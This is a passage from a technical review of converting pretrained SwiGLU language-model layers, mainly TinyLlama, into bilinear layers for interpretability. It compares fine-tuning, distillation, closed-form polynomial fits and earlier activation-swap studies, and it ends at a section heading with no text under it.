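### The October experiment with a matched control

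Pearce and colleagues reported the second experiment in an appendix to their ICLR 2025 paper on bilinear MLPs. They again fine-tuned TinyLlama on FineWeb with one A40, this time for 400 million tokens. They lowered β linearly to 0 over the first 120 million tokens, then trained the bilinear model on the remaining 280 million. They trained the control for the full 400 million tokens without changing β.

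The surrogate finished with a loss about 0.05 nats above the control's, a perplexity ratio of 1.05. This gap is the better estimate of how much conversion raises the loss, because both models had the same amount of training. It was still shrinking when training stopped. Pearce and colleagues only had enough compute to try one schedule, and they expected a better schedule and longer training to narrow the gap further.

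The October result also supports the June claim that the control had plateaued, though only moderately, because the schedules differed. The matched control produced a gap slightly smaller than 0.060. The gap should have been noticeably larger if ordinary fine-tuning had continued to lower TinyLlama's loss well beyond 105 million tokens.

Both experiments used very little text compared with the 3 trillion tokens in TinyLlama's pretraining. Of that total, 105 million tokens is 0.0035 per cent, 400 million is 0.013 per cent, and the 500 million used in the longest run is 0.017 per cent.

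### How much of the gap comes from the architecture

Some of the remaining 0.05-nat gap may be permanent. Bilinear models trained from scratch usually predict text slightly worse than SwiGLU models, and we cannot expect fine-tuning to remove a disadvantage that remains after full training. The rest would come from incomplete adaptation, which more training could reduce.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg wrote that their conversion achieved "the expected loss for a pretrained bilinear model". They had no bilinear TinyLlama trained from scratch to check this against, but smaller models give an indirect estimate.

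The most direct comparison comes from Pearce and colleagues, who trained 6-layer models of about 30 million parameters on TinyStories. After the same number of passes over the data, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear model, 1.332 for a ReLU-gated model and 1.321 for SwiGLU. The bilinear model's loss was 0.016 nats higher than SwiGLU's, which makes its perplexity 1.6 per cent higher. They reported the same pattern at every size they tried.

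The October surrogate and its control had equal data, so the relevant gap for judging the conversion is the architectural gap at equal data. The near-tie at equal computing time (1.337 against 1.336) matters to a developer choosing an architecture.

In Shazeer's larger comparison, described earlier, the bilinear layer's loss was 0.012 nats higher than SwiGLU's and 0.015 higher than GeGLU's. His models filled in missing spans of text instead of predicting the next token. In informal training runs on FineWeb, bilinear and SwiGLU models with about 500 million parameters needed about the same number of steps to reach a loss of 3.0. Those runs tested few settings, so they cannot rule out a loss gap of 0.01 or 0.02 nats.

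If the architectural gap for TinyLlama is 0.016 nats, it explains about a third of the October gap. This assumes that the gap in nats is the same on web text as on TinyStories, whose simple language is easier to predict. If the gap instead grows in proportion to the loss, the 1.2 per cent difference on TinyStories becomes 0.028 nats at the June control's loss of 2.294, or just over half of the October gap. On either assumption, the surrogate was probably still worse than a bilinear model trained from scratch, though only by a few hundredths of a nat. The claim that it had reached the expected loss is therefore too strong.

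In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) argued that bilinear layers sometimes lag behind SwiGLU and GeGLU in performance and data efficiency, and proposed a new gate function to remedy this. Their evidence for the lag comes mainly from image classifiers. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the bilinear network finished with a loss of 0.143, compared with 0.073 for SwiGLU, although both classified 97.8 per cent of the images correctly. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the bilinear network had a loss of 0.567 and an accuracy of 84.6 per cent, compared with 0.361 and 86.8 per cent for SwiGLU.

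Their language results don't show a comparable lag. In 4-layer TinyStories models, the final loss was 1.9065 for the bilinear version and 1.9042 for SwiGLU, a difference of 0.002 nats. A quarter of the way through training, the bilinear model had the lowest loss of all five variants. The reported perplexities, 7.80 and 7.73, imply a larger final difference, but still one under 0.01 nats. These models used vectors of only 128 entries, and Abohwo and Mosen averaged results over five runs only for the image classifiers. The results are too noisy to rank the architectures, but they give no reason to attribute the whole TinyLlama gap to bilinear layers.

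The gate function that Abohwo and Mosen proposed also bears on what conversion removes. In the version they tested, it is

σ(z) = (z − 0.01 · sgn(z)) / (1 + 0.5|z|)

where sgn(z) is 1 for z ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. Apart from its value at exactly zero, this gate function is odd, so a layer that uses it without biases has no odd part, just like a bilinear layer. Even so, the model with this gate reached a TinyStories loss of 1.9020, fractionally better than SwiGLU.

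So training from scratch can compensate for the lack of an odd part, at least in a very small language model. TinyLlama may have had difficulty because its pretraining on 3 trillion tokens had already built computations that rely on the odd part. This would fit the gap's steady decline during fine-tuning, but neither TinyLlama experiment tested the explanation.

### What an average of 0.05 nats can hide

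The loss gap is an average over all tokens in the validation text, so a surrogate that is slightly worse everywhere can have the same gap as one that fails badly in a few places. The table shows three ways to produce a gap of 0.05 nats, assuming the control gives the correct token a probability of 50 per cent and the loss on unaffected tokens stays the same.

| Share of tokens affected | Extra loss on each affected token | Probability of the correct token in the surrogate |
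|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 nats | 47.6% |
| 10% | 0.5 nats | 30.3% |
| 1% | 5 nats | 0.34% |

In the last row, 1% of tokens have an extra loss of 5 nats, which raises the average loss by 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 nats. An extra 5 nats divides the correct token's probability by about 148, so the model effectively can't predict that token anymore. A text of 500 tokens would contain about five such failures.

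Small gains on most tokens can hide even larger failures on the rest. If the surrogate were 0.02 nats better than the control on 99 per cent of tokens and 7 nats worse on the other 1 per cent, the average gap would still be about 0.05 nats.

Interpretability researchers often study behaviour that affects few tokens. The negation circuit described earlier, for example, matters mainly for the word that follows "not" or "never". Conversion could destroy such a circuit without adding much to the average loss, or it could leave the circuit intact and make all other predictions slightly worse. Telling these cases apart would require the loss gap for individual tokens or selected kinds of text, which neither paper reports.

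Two models can also have the same loss while making different predictions. Suppose a context is followed by word A half the time and word B the other half. The control assigns them probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and the surrogate assigns 40 and 60. Both models have an average loss of 0.714 nats in this context, so the loss gap is zero. But if each model outputs its most probable word, the control will output A and the surrogate will output B.

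A direct comparison of the two models' outputs would detect this. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighting each word by the probability the first model gives it. In this example it is

0.6 · ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.081 nats

That exceeds the loss gap in the October experiment, even though the two models in the example have equal losses. The TinyLlama experiments trained the surrogate on text, not on the original model's predictions, so training did not penalise such disagreements. A low loss gap shows that the surrogate is a good language model, but the divergence must also be measured to show that it copies the original well.

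### What the experiments left unmeasured

Neither paper measured the surrogate's divergence from the original or the control, or tested the surrogate on benchmarks such as reading comprehension, factual questions or arithmetic. Changes in average loss predict benchmark scores only loosely, because a benchmark question often depends on a single token. A surrogate might no longer recall a fact or complete a step in a calculation, even if its average loss barely rose.

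The validation text also covered a limited range. In the June experiment, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg trained on texts of up to 512 tokens, while TinyLlama accepts up to 2,048, so their results don't show whether the surrogate can still use information from much earlier in a long document. TinyLlama was also pretrained on code from the StarCoder collection, but the papers report loss only on FineWeb, so the surrogate's ability to read or write code is unknown. Fine-tuning on web text could weaken that ability even in the control, and the conversion might weaken it further.

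Both experiments used the base version of TinyLlama, which only continues text. Chat models are base models trained further to follow instructions, keep to a format and refuse some requests. Fine-tuning a chat model on plain web text could erode these behaviors even if the gate function stayed the same. Converting one would therefore require conversational data and a control fine-tuned on the same data. Loss on web text would be a poor measure of whether the surrogate still refused the same requests as the original.

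The largest omission is that neither paper decomposed the converted TinyLlama weights, although the conversion was meant to allow such analysis. The language-model eigenvectors that Pearce, Dooms and Rigg examined came from a one-layer TinyStories model that was bilinear from the start. The circuit and the survey of feature activations in Pearce and colleagues also came from models trained with bilinear MLPs throughout. It is therefore unknown whether a few eigenvectors would explain the outputs of converted layers as well as they did in those models.

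The converted interaction matrices might keep a long tail of small eigenvalues from the SwiGLU weights, because the June fine-tuning of TinyLlama used no weight decay, a training penalty that pulls weights towards zero. In image classifiers, Pearce and colleagues found that weight decay shrank the many small eigenvalues and left fewer to interpret. They used weight decay of 0.1 when they trained bilinear language models from scratch. Adding weight decay during conversion could help, though it would also push the surrogate's weights further from the original's. Computing the spectra would have settled whether the small eigenvalues were a problem, and it requires no additional training.

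Pearce, Dooms and Rigg tested only whether a pretrained gated model can become a competent bilinear one with little additional training. They did not claim to have explained the original TinyLlama, and they warned that fine-tuning might change its knowledge and circuits unpredictably.

### Does a bilinear layer require training from scratch?

On that narrower point, the results conflict with a claim in the August 2026 tensor-methods survey by Tarasov and colleagues. They write that gated layers remain the default in deployed models, so obtaining a bilinear layer "requires training from scratch". Their example is Llama 3 8B. Replacing its 32 gated MLP layers with bilinear ones would leave the parameter count unchanged, but they say the model would need new pretraining because it would lose its SwiGLU gates.

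This is wrong as a general statement. Both TinyLlama experiments started from pretrained SwiGLU weights and produced working bilinear models with less than 0.02 per cent of the pretraining tokens. The survey cites the paper by Pearce and colleagues for its account of bilinear layers, but its statement doesn't reflect that paper's fine-tuning appendix. The reason it gives, the dominance of gated layers, explains why bilinear models are scarce but doesn't show that fine-tuning cannot produce them.

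The survey describes a similar procedure for compressing models. Researchers replace pretrained weight matrices with smaller approximations, which damages the model, and then retrain it briefly in a stage called healing. One method, CompactifAI, cut the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by a factor of 3.3 and healed it in less than one pass over several datasets. By the survey's calculation, the compressed model kept 97 per cent of the original's average benchmark score. This shows that a pretrained model's internal structure can be changed without training it again from scratch. Bilinear conversion also damages a model and then repairs it, but it changes the function that each layer computes instead of approximating the weights, so success at compression doesn't guarantee that conversion will work on a model of that size.

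The survey's statement is easier to defend if it is limited to someone who wants the best bilinear model for a given size and has the compute to pretrain it. The TinyLlama experiments left a gap of about 0.05 nats, and estimates from smaller models suggest that training from scratch would have left a smaller one. Training from scratch would not help someone who wants to understand an existing model.

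Both experiments used the same 1.1-billion-parameter model, so they don't show whether the loss gap or the number of tokens needed grows with model size. Neither converted a GeGLU model such as Gemma, although a β schedule could start from the Swish approximation of GELU.

The 2026 survey is little help in finding later work. Its interpretability section discusses three substantive contributions but describes no conversion of a pretrained gated model, whether larger than TinyLlama or with GeGLU gates. This is weak evidence that no such conversion exists, because the section also omits the TinyLlama result. The direct evidence considered here therefore consists of two 2024 experiments, by overlapping groups of researchers, on one model and one source of text.

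## Distilling or fitting a bilinear replacement to the original layer

Both TinyLlama conversions trained the surrogate to predict text, so their objective didn't refer to the original model at all. Write q(w|c) for the probability that the surrogate gives to word w after context c. Fine-tuning minimises

L_text = −E[log q(w|c)]

where the average runs over contexts and the words that actually follow them. Any change that improves prediction lowers this loss. Distillation instead penalises every departure from the original, including corrections of the original's mistakes.

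Suppose the original model gives the correct answer to a factual question a probability of 30 per cent and a popular misconception 70 per cent. Fine-tuning on text that contains the correct answer favours a surrogate with the two probabilities swapped, because its loss on that answer is 0.36 nats, compared with 1.20 for the original. Distillation discourages the swap because it gives the surrogate a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.34 nats from the original. Someone who wants to know why the original repeats the misconception needs a surrogate that repeats it too.

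For the same reason, the model that supplies the targets (the teacher) should be the original model. *QuLoC* (2026), a method for compressing Qwen3.5-4B, can use the larger Qwen3.5-27B as a teacher. That makes sense when the aim is a good small model, but a surrogate trained this way would partly reflect the larger model.

### Matching layers and matching predictions

One way to distil is to regress on each layer's outputs:

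L_layer = Σ_ℓ E‖f_ℓ(x) − g_ℓ(x)‖²

Here f_ℓ is the original MLP in layer ℓ, g_ℓ is its bilinear replacement, and x is an input that f_ℓ receives when the original model processes text. Researchers usually divide the squared error by the variance of the layer's output, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). R² is 1 − FVU.

The other way is to match the two models' next-word distributions. With p for the original's probabilities, the loss is the average KL divergence:

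L_out = E_c Σ_w p(w|c) log[p(w|c) / q(w|c)]

Only the term containing log q depends on the surrogate, so minimising L_out is the same as minimising L_text with the original model's next-word probabilities in place of the actual next word.

A low L_layer doesn't guarantee similar predictions, because squared error counts all directions equally while later layers may depend heavily on a few. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) computes the best linear approximation to every MLP layer in three small language models. In the first layer of llama-160m, a SwiGLU model, the linear map had an R² of 0.96, but swapping it in raised perplexity from about 41 to about 117, which adds roughly one nat of loss per token. A high R² can also come from very few output coordinates. In GPT-2's third layer, the linear map's R² was 0.996 overall but only 0.16 for the median coordinate,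 because one direction carried almost all the variance.

Layer regression also uses inputs recorded from the intact original, so it doesn't train a replacement to cope with the errors of earlier ones.

A low L_out does not constrain the internal computation, so one layer can still take over what another computed in the original. Freezing the attention weights would prevent some of these shifts, but not those between MLP layers. The loss also weights each word by the original's probability for it, so some conspicuous changes barely increase it. Shifting 5 per cent of the probability to a word that the original practically rules out adds only 0.05 nats if the other probabilities shrink in proportion.

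Matching only a classifier's final decisions is an even weaker requirement. *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference* (2026) looks for a quadratic that can replace ReLU in a trained classifier without changing its decisions on a calibration set. The paper notes that fitting the activations often requires higher-degree polynomials. A quadratic that preserves decisions can therefore describe the layer poorly.

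The losses can be combined. *EncFormer* (2026), which adapts the language model BERT to run on encrypted data, sums a loss on the correct labels, a KL divergence from the teacher's outputs, and the squared differences between selected internal activations. A surrogate meant for interpretability should leave out the label term, which rewards correcting the original's mistakes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses no label term and trains corrections to sparse versions of MLP layers on both per-layer FVU and KL divergence from the original model. A bilinear surrogate could use the same combination, possibly with another term for matching the original's responses to interventions.

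### Belrose and Rigg's closed-form approximation

Layer regression normally requires gradient descent on recorded activations. Belrose and Rigg (2025) showed in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* that, if the inputs are Gaussian, formulas can instead give the polynomial of a chosen degree with the smallest mean squared error. They chose the Gaussian because it has the most entropy of any distribution with a given mean and covariance, so it assumes as little as possible about the data beyond those statistics. They hoped this would reveal features of the model rather than of a dataset.

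For a linear approximation βᵀx + α, ordinary least squares gives

β = Cov[x]⁻¹ Cov[x, f(x)]  and  α = E[f(x)] − βᵀE[x]

The difficulty is computing the averages that involve f. In an ungated MLP, each pre-activation y is a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs and is therefore Gaussian itself. The mean of φ(y), where φ is the activation function, is then a one-dimensional integral. It has an exact formula for ReLU and GELU, and numerical integration handles other functions. The covariances follow from Stein's lemma, a property of Gaussian variables:

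Cov(φ(y), xⱼ) = Cov(y, xⱼ) · E[φ′(y)]

The quadratic case treats every product xᵢxⱼ as an additional input and repeats the regression. This requires averages such as E[φ(y)xᵢxⱼ], which involve three correlated variables. Belrose and Rigg reduce them to one-dimensional integrals by splitting each input into a part that depends linearly on y and an independent remainder:

xᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢy + eᵢ

Multiplying out and averaging gives

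E[φ(y)xᵢxⱼ] = bᵢbⱼE[φ(y)y²] + (aᵢbⱼ + aⱼbᵢ)E[φ(y)y] + (aᵢaⱼ + Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ))E[φ(y)]

(The paper's version of this formula multiplies aᵢaⱼ by the covariance in the last term, but it should add them.) The same expansion works for any number of factors, so it also covers gated layers. A gated unit outputs φ(y)z, where z is the up pre-activation, and z becomes another Gaussian factor in the average. The quadratic coefficients for each output form a symmetric matrix, which the eigenvector method for bilinear layers can decompose.

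### Variance explained and the adversarial test

Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer that classifies MNIST digits. They modelled the images as a mixture of ten Gaussians, one for each digit. At the end of training, quadratic approximations explained over 95 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs. This figure is for samples from the mixture, not the original images, although people find the samples hard to tell from real digits.

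They also fitted approximations to checkpoints saved during training. The linear approximation's unexplained variance began to rise sharply between 500 and 1,000 training steps and kept rising until about 4,000, while the quadratic's stayed nearly constant. They concluded that the network was learning mostly quadratic features in this period.

Next they tested whether the approximation identified directions that the original network relies on. A singular value decomposition of the linear coefficients ranked the input directions by their effect on the ten outputs. They removed the top directions from every test image and ran the altered images through the ReLU network. Removing four directions brought its accuracy below 50 per cent. Removing all ten, out of 784 input dimensions, left it close to random guessing, although people could still read the digits.

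The linear approximation depends only on these ten directions in the image, so removing all of them was certain to make it fail. The ReLU network could have used other information, but its accuracy fell at a similar rate to that of both approximations. This is good evidence that the linear approximation found directions that matter causally in the original network.

The attack is weaker evidence for bilinear conversion because it used only the linear coefficients, whereas a bilinear layer without biases has only quadratic ones. Pearce and colleagues built attacks from the eigenvectors of quadratic coefficients, but they applied them to an image classifier that was bilinear from the start. Neither experiment used an eigenvector from a quadratic approximation to change the behaviour of the original nonlinear model.

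### Obstacles in language models

Belrose and Rigg derived formulas for gated layers and included them in their code, but their experiments didn't cover gated layers or language models. The Gaussian assumption is also more doubtful in language models. Whipp found that in an early GPT-2 layer, one output coordinate had about 100 times the median variance, and input variance differed between directions by a factor of up to 30 million. A Gaussian can have such unequal variances, but it cannot reproduce rare extreme values or clusters of similar tokens. Where the assumption is too restrictive, Belrose and Rigg recommend refining the closed-form solution by gradient descent on samples from the real distribution.

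Size is also an obstacle, because an explicit quadratic approximation stores one coefficient for each output and each pair of inputs. Qwen3.5-4B has vectors of 2,560 entries, which gives 8.4 billion coefficients per layer, about 119 times the number of parameters in the original MLP. Solving the regression can be harder still, because it requires a matrix of covariances between all the products of two inputs. For MNIST, that matrix has 95 billion entries, too many to fit in the memory of an H100 graphics card. For Qwen3.5-4B, it would have about 10¹³. Belrose and Rigg therefore computed the MNIST quadratic for standard normal inputs and then adjusted it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture.

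A bilinear layer does not need to store these coefficients separately because its three weight matrices define all of them, so the size limit applies only to the explicit coefficient table. Gaussian inputs simplify the fit further, because the best quadratic approximation to a hidden unit then depends only on that unit's own gate and up pre-activations.

Belrose and Rigg say that their approach can do little by itself to interpret a layer if even the best quadratic misses much of the layer's output. A cubic might fit better, but storing and solving for its coefficients would be infeasible at these sizes.

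### One SwiGLU unit with Gaussian inputs

A single hidden unit shows what the best bilinear replacement looks like. Let its gate pre-activation z and up pre-activation u be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The SwiGLU unit outputs SiLU(z)u, and the replacement outputs (az + b)u. Because u is independent of z and has a mean square of 1, the expected squared error is

E[(SiLU(z) − az − b)²]

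Finding a and b is therefore an ordinary linear regression of SiLU(z) on z. SiLU(z) is z/2 plus an even function, which is uncorrelated with z here, so the best slope is exactly ½. The best constant is the mean of SiLU(z), which is 0.2066 by numerical integration, so the best gate is z/2 + 0.207.

The unit's mean squared output, E[SiLU(z)²], is 0.3558. The z/2 term accounts for 0.2500 of it and the constant for 0.2066² = 0.0427, which leaves 0.0631 unaccounted for. The bilinear unit therefore captures 0.2500/0.3558 = 70.3 per cent without the constant and 82.3 per cent with it. The same calculation for GELU gives a constant of 1/(2√π) = 0.282.

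| Original unit | Best constant | Captured by z/2 alone | Captured with the constant | Not captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 0.207 | 70.3% | 82.3% | 17.7% |
| GeGLU | 0.282 | 58.8% | 77.5% | 22.5% |

No other quadratic function of z and u does better under these assumptions, because terms such as z² and u² are uncorrelated with the unit's output. If every unit in a layer with Gaussian inputs meets the assumptions, the best replacement for the layer consists of the best replacements for its units, because the best quadratic approximation to a sum is the sum of the best quadratic approximations to its terms. Fitting the units jointly is therefore no better than fitting them separately. The share captured for the whole layer can still differ from 82 per cent, since the units' outputs may reinforce or cancel one another.

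The percentages depend strongly on where the gate pre-activations are centred. If z has mean −1 instead of 0, so that the gate is mostly closed, the best line becomes 0.178z + 0.053 and captures only 54 per cent of the mean squared output. Keeping the gate at z/2 would be worse than removing the unit, because its mean squared error would be 3.2 times the unit's mean squared output. The slope matters far more than the constant here, since the best line through zero captures 53 per cent. It would therefore make sense to measure each unit's gate pre-activations on text and fit a separate slope and constant before any retraining.

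### Why gate biases matter

The constant in the fitted gate is a bias. Adding a vector b of gate biases to the β = 0 layer gives

D[(½Gx + b) ⊙ Ux] = ½D[Gx ⊙ Ux] + D[b ⊙ Ux]

The second term is linear in x, and conversion at fixed weights otherwise drops linear responses. Restoring the linear part in the Gaussian fit requires one extra parameter per hidden unit, which increases the parameter count of a TinyLlama layer by less than 0.02 per cent.

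A converted model will not have these biases unless someone adds them, because the Qwen3, Llama and Gemma MLPs have no biases and lowering β doesn't create any. A large component common to all of a layer's inputs can act as a bias, but some layers may not have one.

Pearce and colleagues rarely needed biases in their bilinear models, but those models didn't start from weights trained with SiLU, whose average output is nonzero. Biases helped greatly in one of their image tasks, which involved classifying whether a digit was similar enough to a hidden target image. This requires a threshold, and networks without biases used quadratic patterns instead, which didn't generalise well.

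They also warn that training often fails to use biases and falls back on quadratic patterns, which is a reason to start the gate biases at fitted values such as 0.207 instead of zero. Neither TinyLlama paper compares conversion with and without biases, so the effect of biases on the loss gap is unknown.

Biases make the later analysis only slightly harder. Along an output direction r, the layer's output becomes xᵀQx + ℓ·x, where ℓ is a vector computed from U, D and b. The eigenvectors of Q still describe the quadratic part, and ℓ gives the linear part. Because the linear term makes the output differ between x and −x, an analyst can no longer ignore the sign of an input direction. Biases on the up branch as well would add another linear term and a constant.

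### Fits to pretrained language models

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have distilled a pretrained gated layer in a language model into a full-width bilinear or quadratic layer, so there are no published fidelity figures for this conversion. The closest experiment is Whipp's, which added a small bilinear term to the linear approximations described earlier. He recorded 15,000 to 30,000 input and output vectors per layer on Wikipedia text and kept a fifth of them for testing. The bilinear term had rank 16, making it roughly comparable to a bilinear layer with 16 hidden units. As a control, he also fitted a small two-layer GELU network with about twice as many parameters as the linear map.

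| Layer of llama-160m | Linear R² | Linear plus rank-16 bilinear R² | Two-layer GELU R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.402 | 0.475 | 0.483 |
| Eleventh | 0.527 | 0.539 | 0.585 |

Across all 36 layers of GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, the median gain from the bilinear term was below 0.01 and the largest was 0.13. The results were weaker still on two layers of TinyLlama, where the linear map reached an R² of 0.04 to 0.07 and the bilinear term added at most 0.001.

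Whipp concluded that most of what the linear map misses is not a simple product of inputs. This conclusion is too broad for bilinear conversion. A llama-160m layer has 3,072 hidden units and a TinyLlama layer has 5,632, so a rank-16 term may miss most of a quadratic function spread across them. He acknowledges that a higher rank might recover more. The successful fine-tuning of TinyLlama doesn't settle the question, because it may have changed what each layer computes. Fitting full-width bilinear replacements to a few layers would settle it directly.

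His swap tests support including L_out in the training objective. Adding the bilinear term to the linear map for llama-160m's first layer raised R² by only 0.002, but it cut the perplexity increase caused by the swap from 76 to 43. The tests also show that training on text can hide a poor copy. Replacing the second layer with the linear-plus-bilinear map raised perplexity by 14.5. After 200 steps of fine-tuning the replacement on Wikipedia text, the model's perplexity was 6.5 below that of the untouched original, because the replacement had adapted to Wikipedia. The original layer, fine-tuned in the same way, ended 16.0 below, so the replacement was still worse.

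Gradient descent can also understate how well a replacement could fit the original layer. On GPT-2's second layer, a linear map trained for 3,000 steps had an R² of about 0.25, while the exact least-squares solution had 0.95. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) also solves for its linear replacements directly, using a method chosen for its stability on such uneven activations. Anyone fitting a bilinear layer could first solve for the linear part exactly, to avoid mistaking slow training for a limit of the architecture.

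*The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) gives a more pessimistic result for the ungated MLPs of GPT-2 small. Balogh subtracted the best linear approximation and fitted polynomials of degree 2 to 7 to the remainder. On the 10% of tokens with the largest remainders, R² never exceeded 0.06 in layer 9 or 0.26 in layer 11. He attributes this to hidden units that act like switches, which smooth polynomials approximate badly. The fits used only 50 directions of the input and concentrated on the hardest tokens, so they don't set an upper limit on how well a full bilinear layer could fit. GPT-2 also lacks the multiplication that a gated layer shares with its bilinear replacement. Still, a SwiGLU layer whose gates mostly act as switches would be hard to fit for the same reason.

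Other recent replacements for MLP layers keep more of the nonlinearity. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) splits a layer into many specialised sublayers and extends the method to gated layers, but leaves the gate function in place. In *Rationally Linearized MLPs*, Sehanobish, Kim and colleagues (2026) replace the activation function with a ratio of low-degree polynomials, which, unlike a polynomial, can level off for large inputs. They aim to reduce computation and report results on language models, among other applications. Neither method produces an interaction matrix with eigenvectors to study.

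## Activation swaps in larger pretrained models

The TinyLlama experiments don't show how bilinear conversion would work in a model with 7 billion parameters or more. Engineers have changed the activation functions of pretrained models that large for other purposes. Replacing SiLU or GELU with ReLU speeds a model up, because ReLU outputs many exact zeros and the hardware can skip the computations that depend on them. Replacing SiLU or GELU with polynomials lets a model run on encrypted data. Like bilinear conversion, both changes start from the pretrained weights, alter every MLP layer, and usually require further training to restore the model's performance.

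### From SiLU to ReLU

Swish approaches ReLU as β goes to infinity and becomes linear at β = 0, so converting a model to ReLU moves β in the opposite direction from converting it to bilinear form. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) replaced the SiLU gate of Llama 7B and the GELU in the ungated MLP layers of Falcon 7B with ReLU in a single step. They then trained both models on 30 billion tokens of web text at a constant learning rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the lost accuracy returned early in training.

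In *ProSparse*, Song, Han and colleagues (2024) wanted more zeros than ReLU alone produces. They also switched to ReLU in one step, but then added a penalty on the size of the hidden units' outputs and raised it in stages. They trained LLaMA2-7B on 10.5 billion tokens with plain ReLU and 24.1 billion with the penalty. Finally, they set gate values below 0.01 to zero, after which about 89 per cent of the hidden units' outputs were zero.

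In *Turbo Sparse*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2024) applied ReLU to the up branch as well as the gate, so a hidden unit is active only when both pre-activations are positive. They trained Mistral-7B and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral-47B on 150 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶, and then fine-tuned both on instructions.

The table gives average benchmark scores in per cent. Each study used different benchmarks, so the scores are comparable only within a study.

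| Study | Original model | Further tokens | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | Llama 7B | 30 billion | 68.4 | 67.1 |
| Mirzadeh and colleagues | Falcon 7B | 30 billion | 66.8 | 65.2 |
| Song, Han and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B | 34.6 billion | 38.0 | 38.5 |
| Song, Han and colleagues | LLaMA2-13B | 134 billion | 44.1 | 44.9 |
| Song, Han and colleagues | MiniCPM-1B | 473 billion | 44.4 | 44.7 |
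| Song, Xie and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 150 billion | 61.6 | 63.7 |
| Song, Xie and colleagues | Mixtral-47B | 150 billion | 69.3 | 71.8 |

(In the first study, the original Llama's listed score of 69.9 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion, suggests a drop of almost 15 points on that task. The figure is probably an error, because the reported average implies a score of about 56.)

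### What the averages hide

Five of the seven models scored higher after conversion, but the new data probably explains this, as it did for TinyLlama. Song, Han and colleagues' training mixture included instruction data, which often improves benchmark scores. When they trained LLaMA2-7B on the same 34.6 billion tokens with plain ReLU and no penalty, it averaged 41.4, which is 3.4 points above the original. Switching to ReLU is unlikely to have caused such a gain. Their main comparison is with the original LLaMA2 rather than a SiLU model trained on the same mixture, so it doesn't show how much the swap itself lowers scores.

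Turbo Sparse has the same problem. Its data included mathematical text and worked problems, and Mistral's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, rose from 40.2 to 50.8 after conversion. Mistral's average on the other five benchmarks barely changed, from 66.1 to 66.2, though its score on one of them, WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to, fell by 3.1 points. Mixtral improved on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but its scores on the other four benchmarks fell by up to 1.4 points.

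In one fairer comparison, Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 7B with SiLU, GELU or ReLU on its gate and tested each version on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. All three scored between 34 and 36 per cent, which suggests that the ReLU swap itself barely lowers accuracy, at least on this test. They ran the same comparison on Falcon, but its scores of 26 to 28 per cent were too close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing to be informative.

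A model's average score can also stay stable while particular skills change a lot. Song, Han and colleagues evaluated ReluLLaMA-7B, an earlier ReLU conversion of LLaMA2-7B, whose average was only 0.3 points below the original's. Its GSM8K score had fallen from 13.0 to 5.8 and its MMLU score from 44.5 to 38.6. A 26-point gain on TyDi QA, a reading test in several languages, helped offset these losses. Song, Han and colleagues' own 7B model gained half a point on average but lost 13.5 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. A bilinear surrogate with a good average could have similar losses on individual benchmarks.

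### Quadratic activations and distillation

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data that it cannot read. Secure multi-party computation splits the data into shares, so that no party sees all of it. Both methods handle addition and multiplication much more easily than comparisons or exponentials. In the system used by Li, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *MPCFormer*, a multiplication takes one round of communication between the parties and a comparison takes seven. They therefore replaced the GELU in BERT, a language model that mainly classifies text, with the quadratic

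0.125z² + 0.25z + 0.5

BERT's MLP layers have no gate, so this change makes each layer's output a quadratic function of its input, with linear and constant terms. An analyst could decompose such a layer with eigenvectors, as with a bilinear layer that has biases. MPCFormer was built for privacy, but it is the closest precedent for converting every MLP layer of a pretrained model into a form that can be decomposed this way.

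Li and colleagues swapped the activation functions in BERT models already fine-tuned for particular tasks, then compared two ways of recovering the lost performance. One was ordinary training on the task. The other was distillation, which trained the modified model to match the original's embeddings, attention matrices and hidden states after each block, and then its final predictions.

The 12-layer BERT-base averaged 73.1 on three language-understanding tasks before the activation swap. After the swap, with softmax unchanged, it averaged 43.0 with ordinary training and 72.6 with distillation. A quadratic model trained on the same tasks from random weights averaged 40.8, so without distillation the pretrained weights added only about two points.

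The deeper BERT-large did even worse without distillation. The original averaged 85.3 on four test sets, while the converted model averaged 43.5 after ordinary training and 59.3 when trained from random weights. Distillation raised the score to 84.6. In this test, Li and colleagues also replaced the softmax with a simpler function based on ReLU, so the quadratic activation may not fully account for the lower scores.

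They attributed the failures without distillation to task datasets that are too small to retrain a heavily altered model, and to quadratic activations, which can cause exploding gradients. The slope of their quadratic is 0.25z + 0.25, which reaches 5.25 at z = 20, while GELU's slope there is about 1. Training multiplies these slopes across layers, so a few large values can produce very large weight updates. Distillation helps by giving each layer its own target, so training doesn't depend only on a signal passed back from the output.

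### The same quadratic in a SwiGLU model

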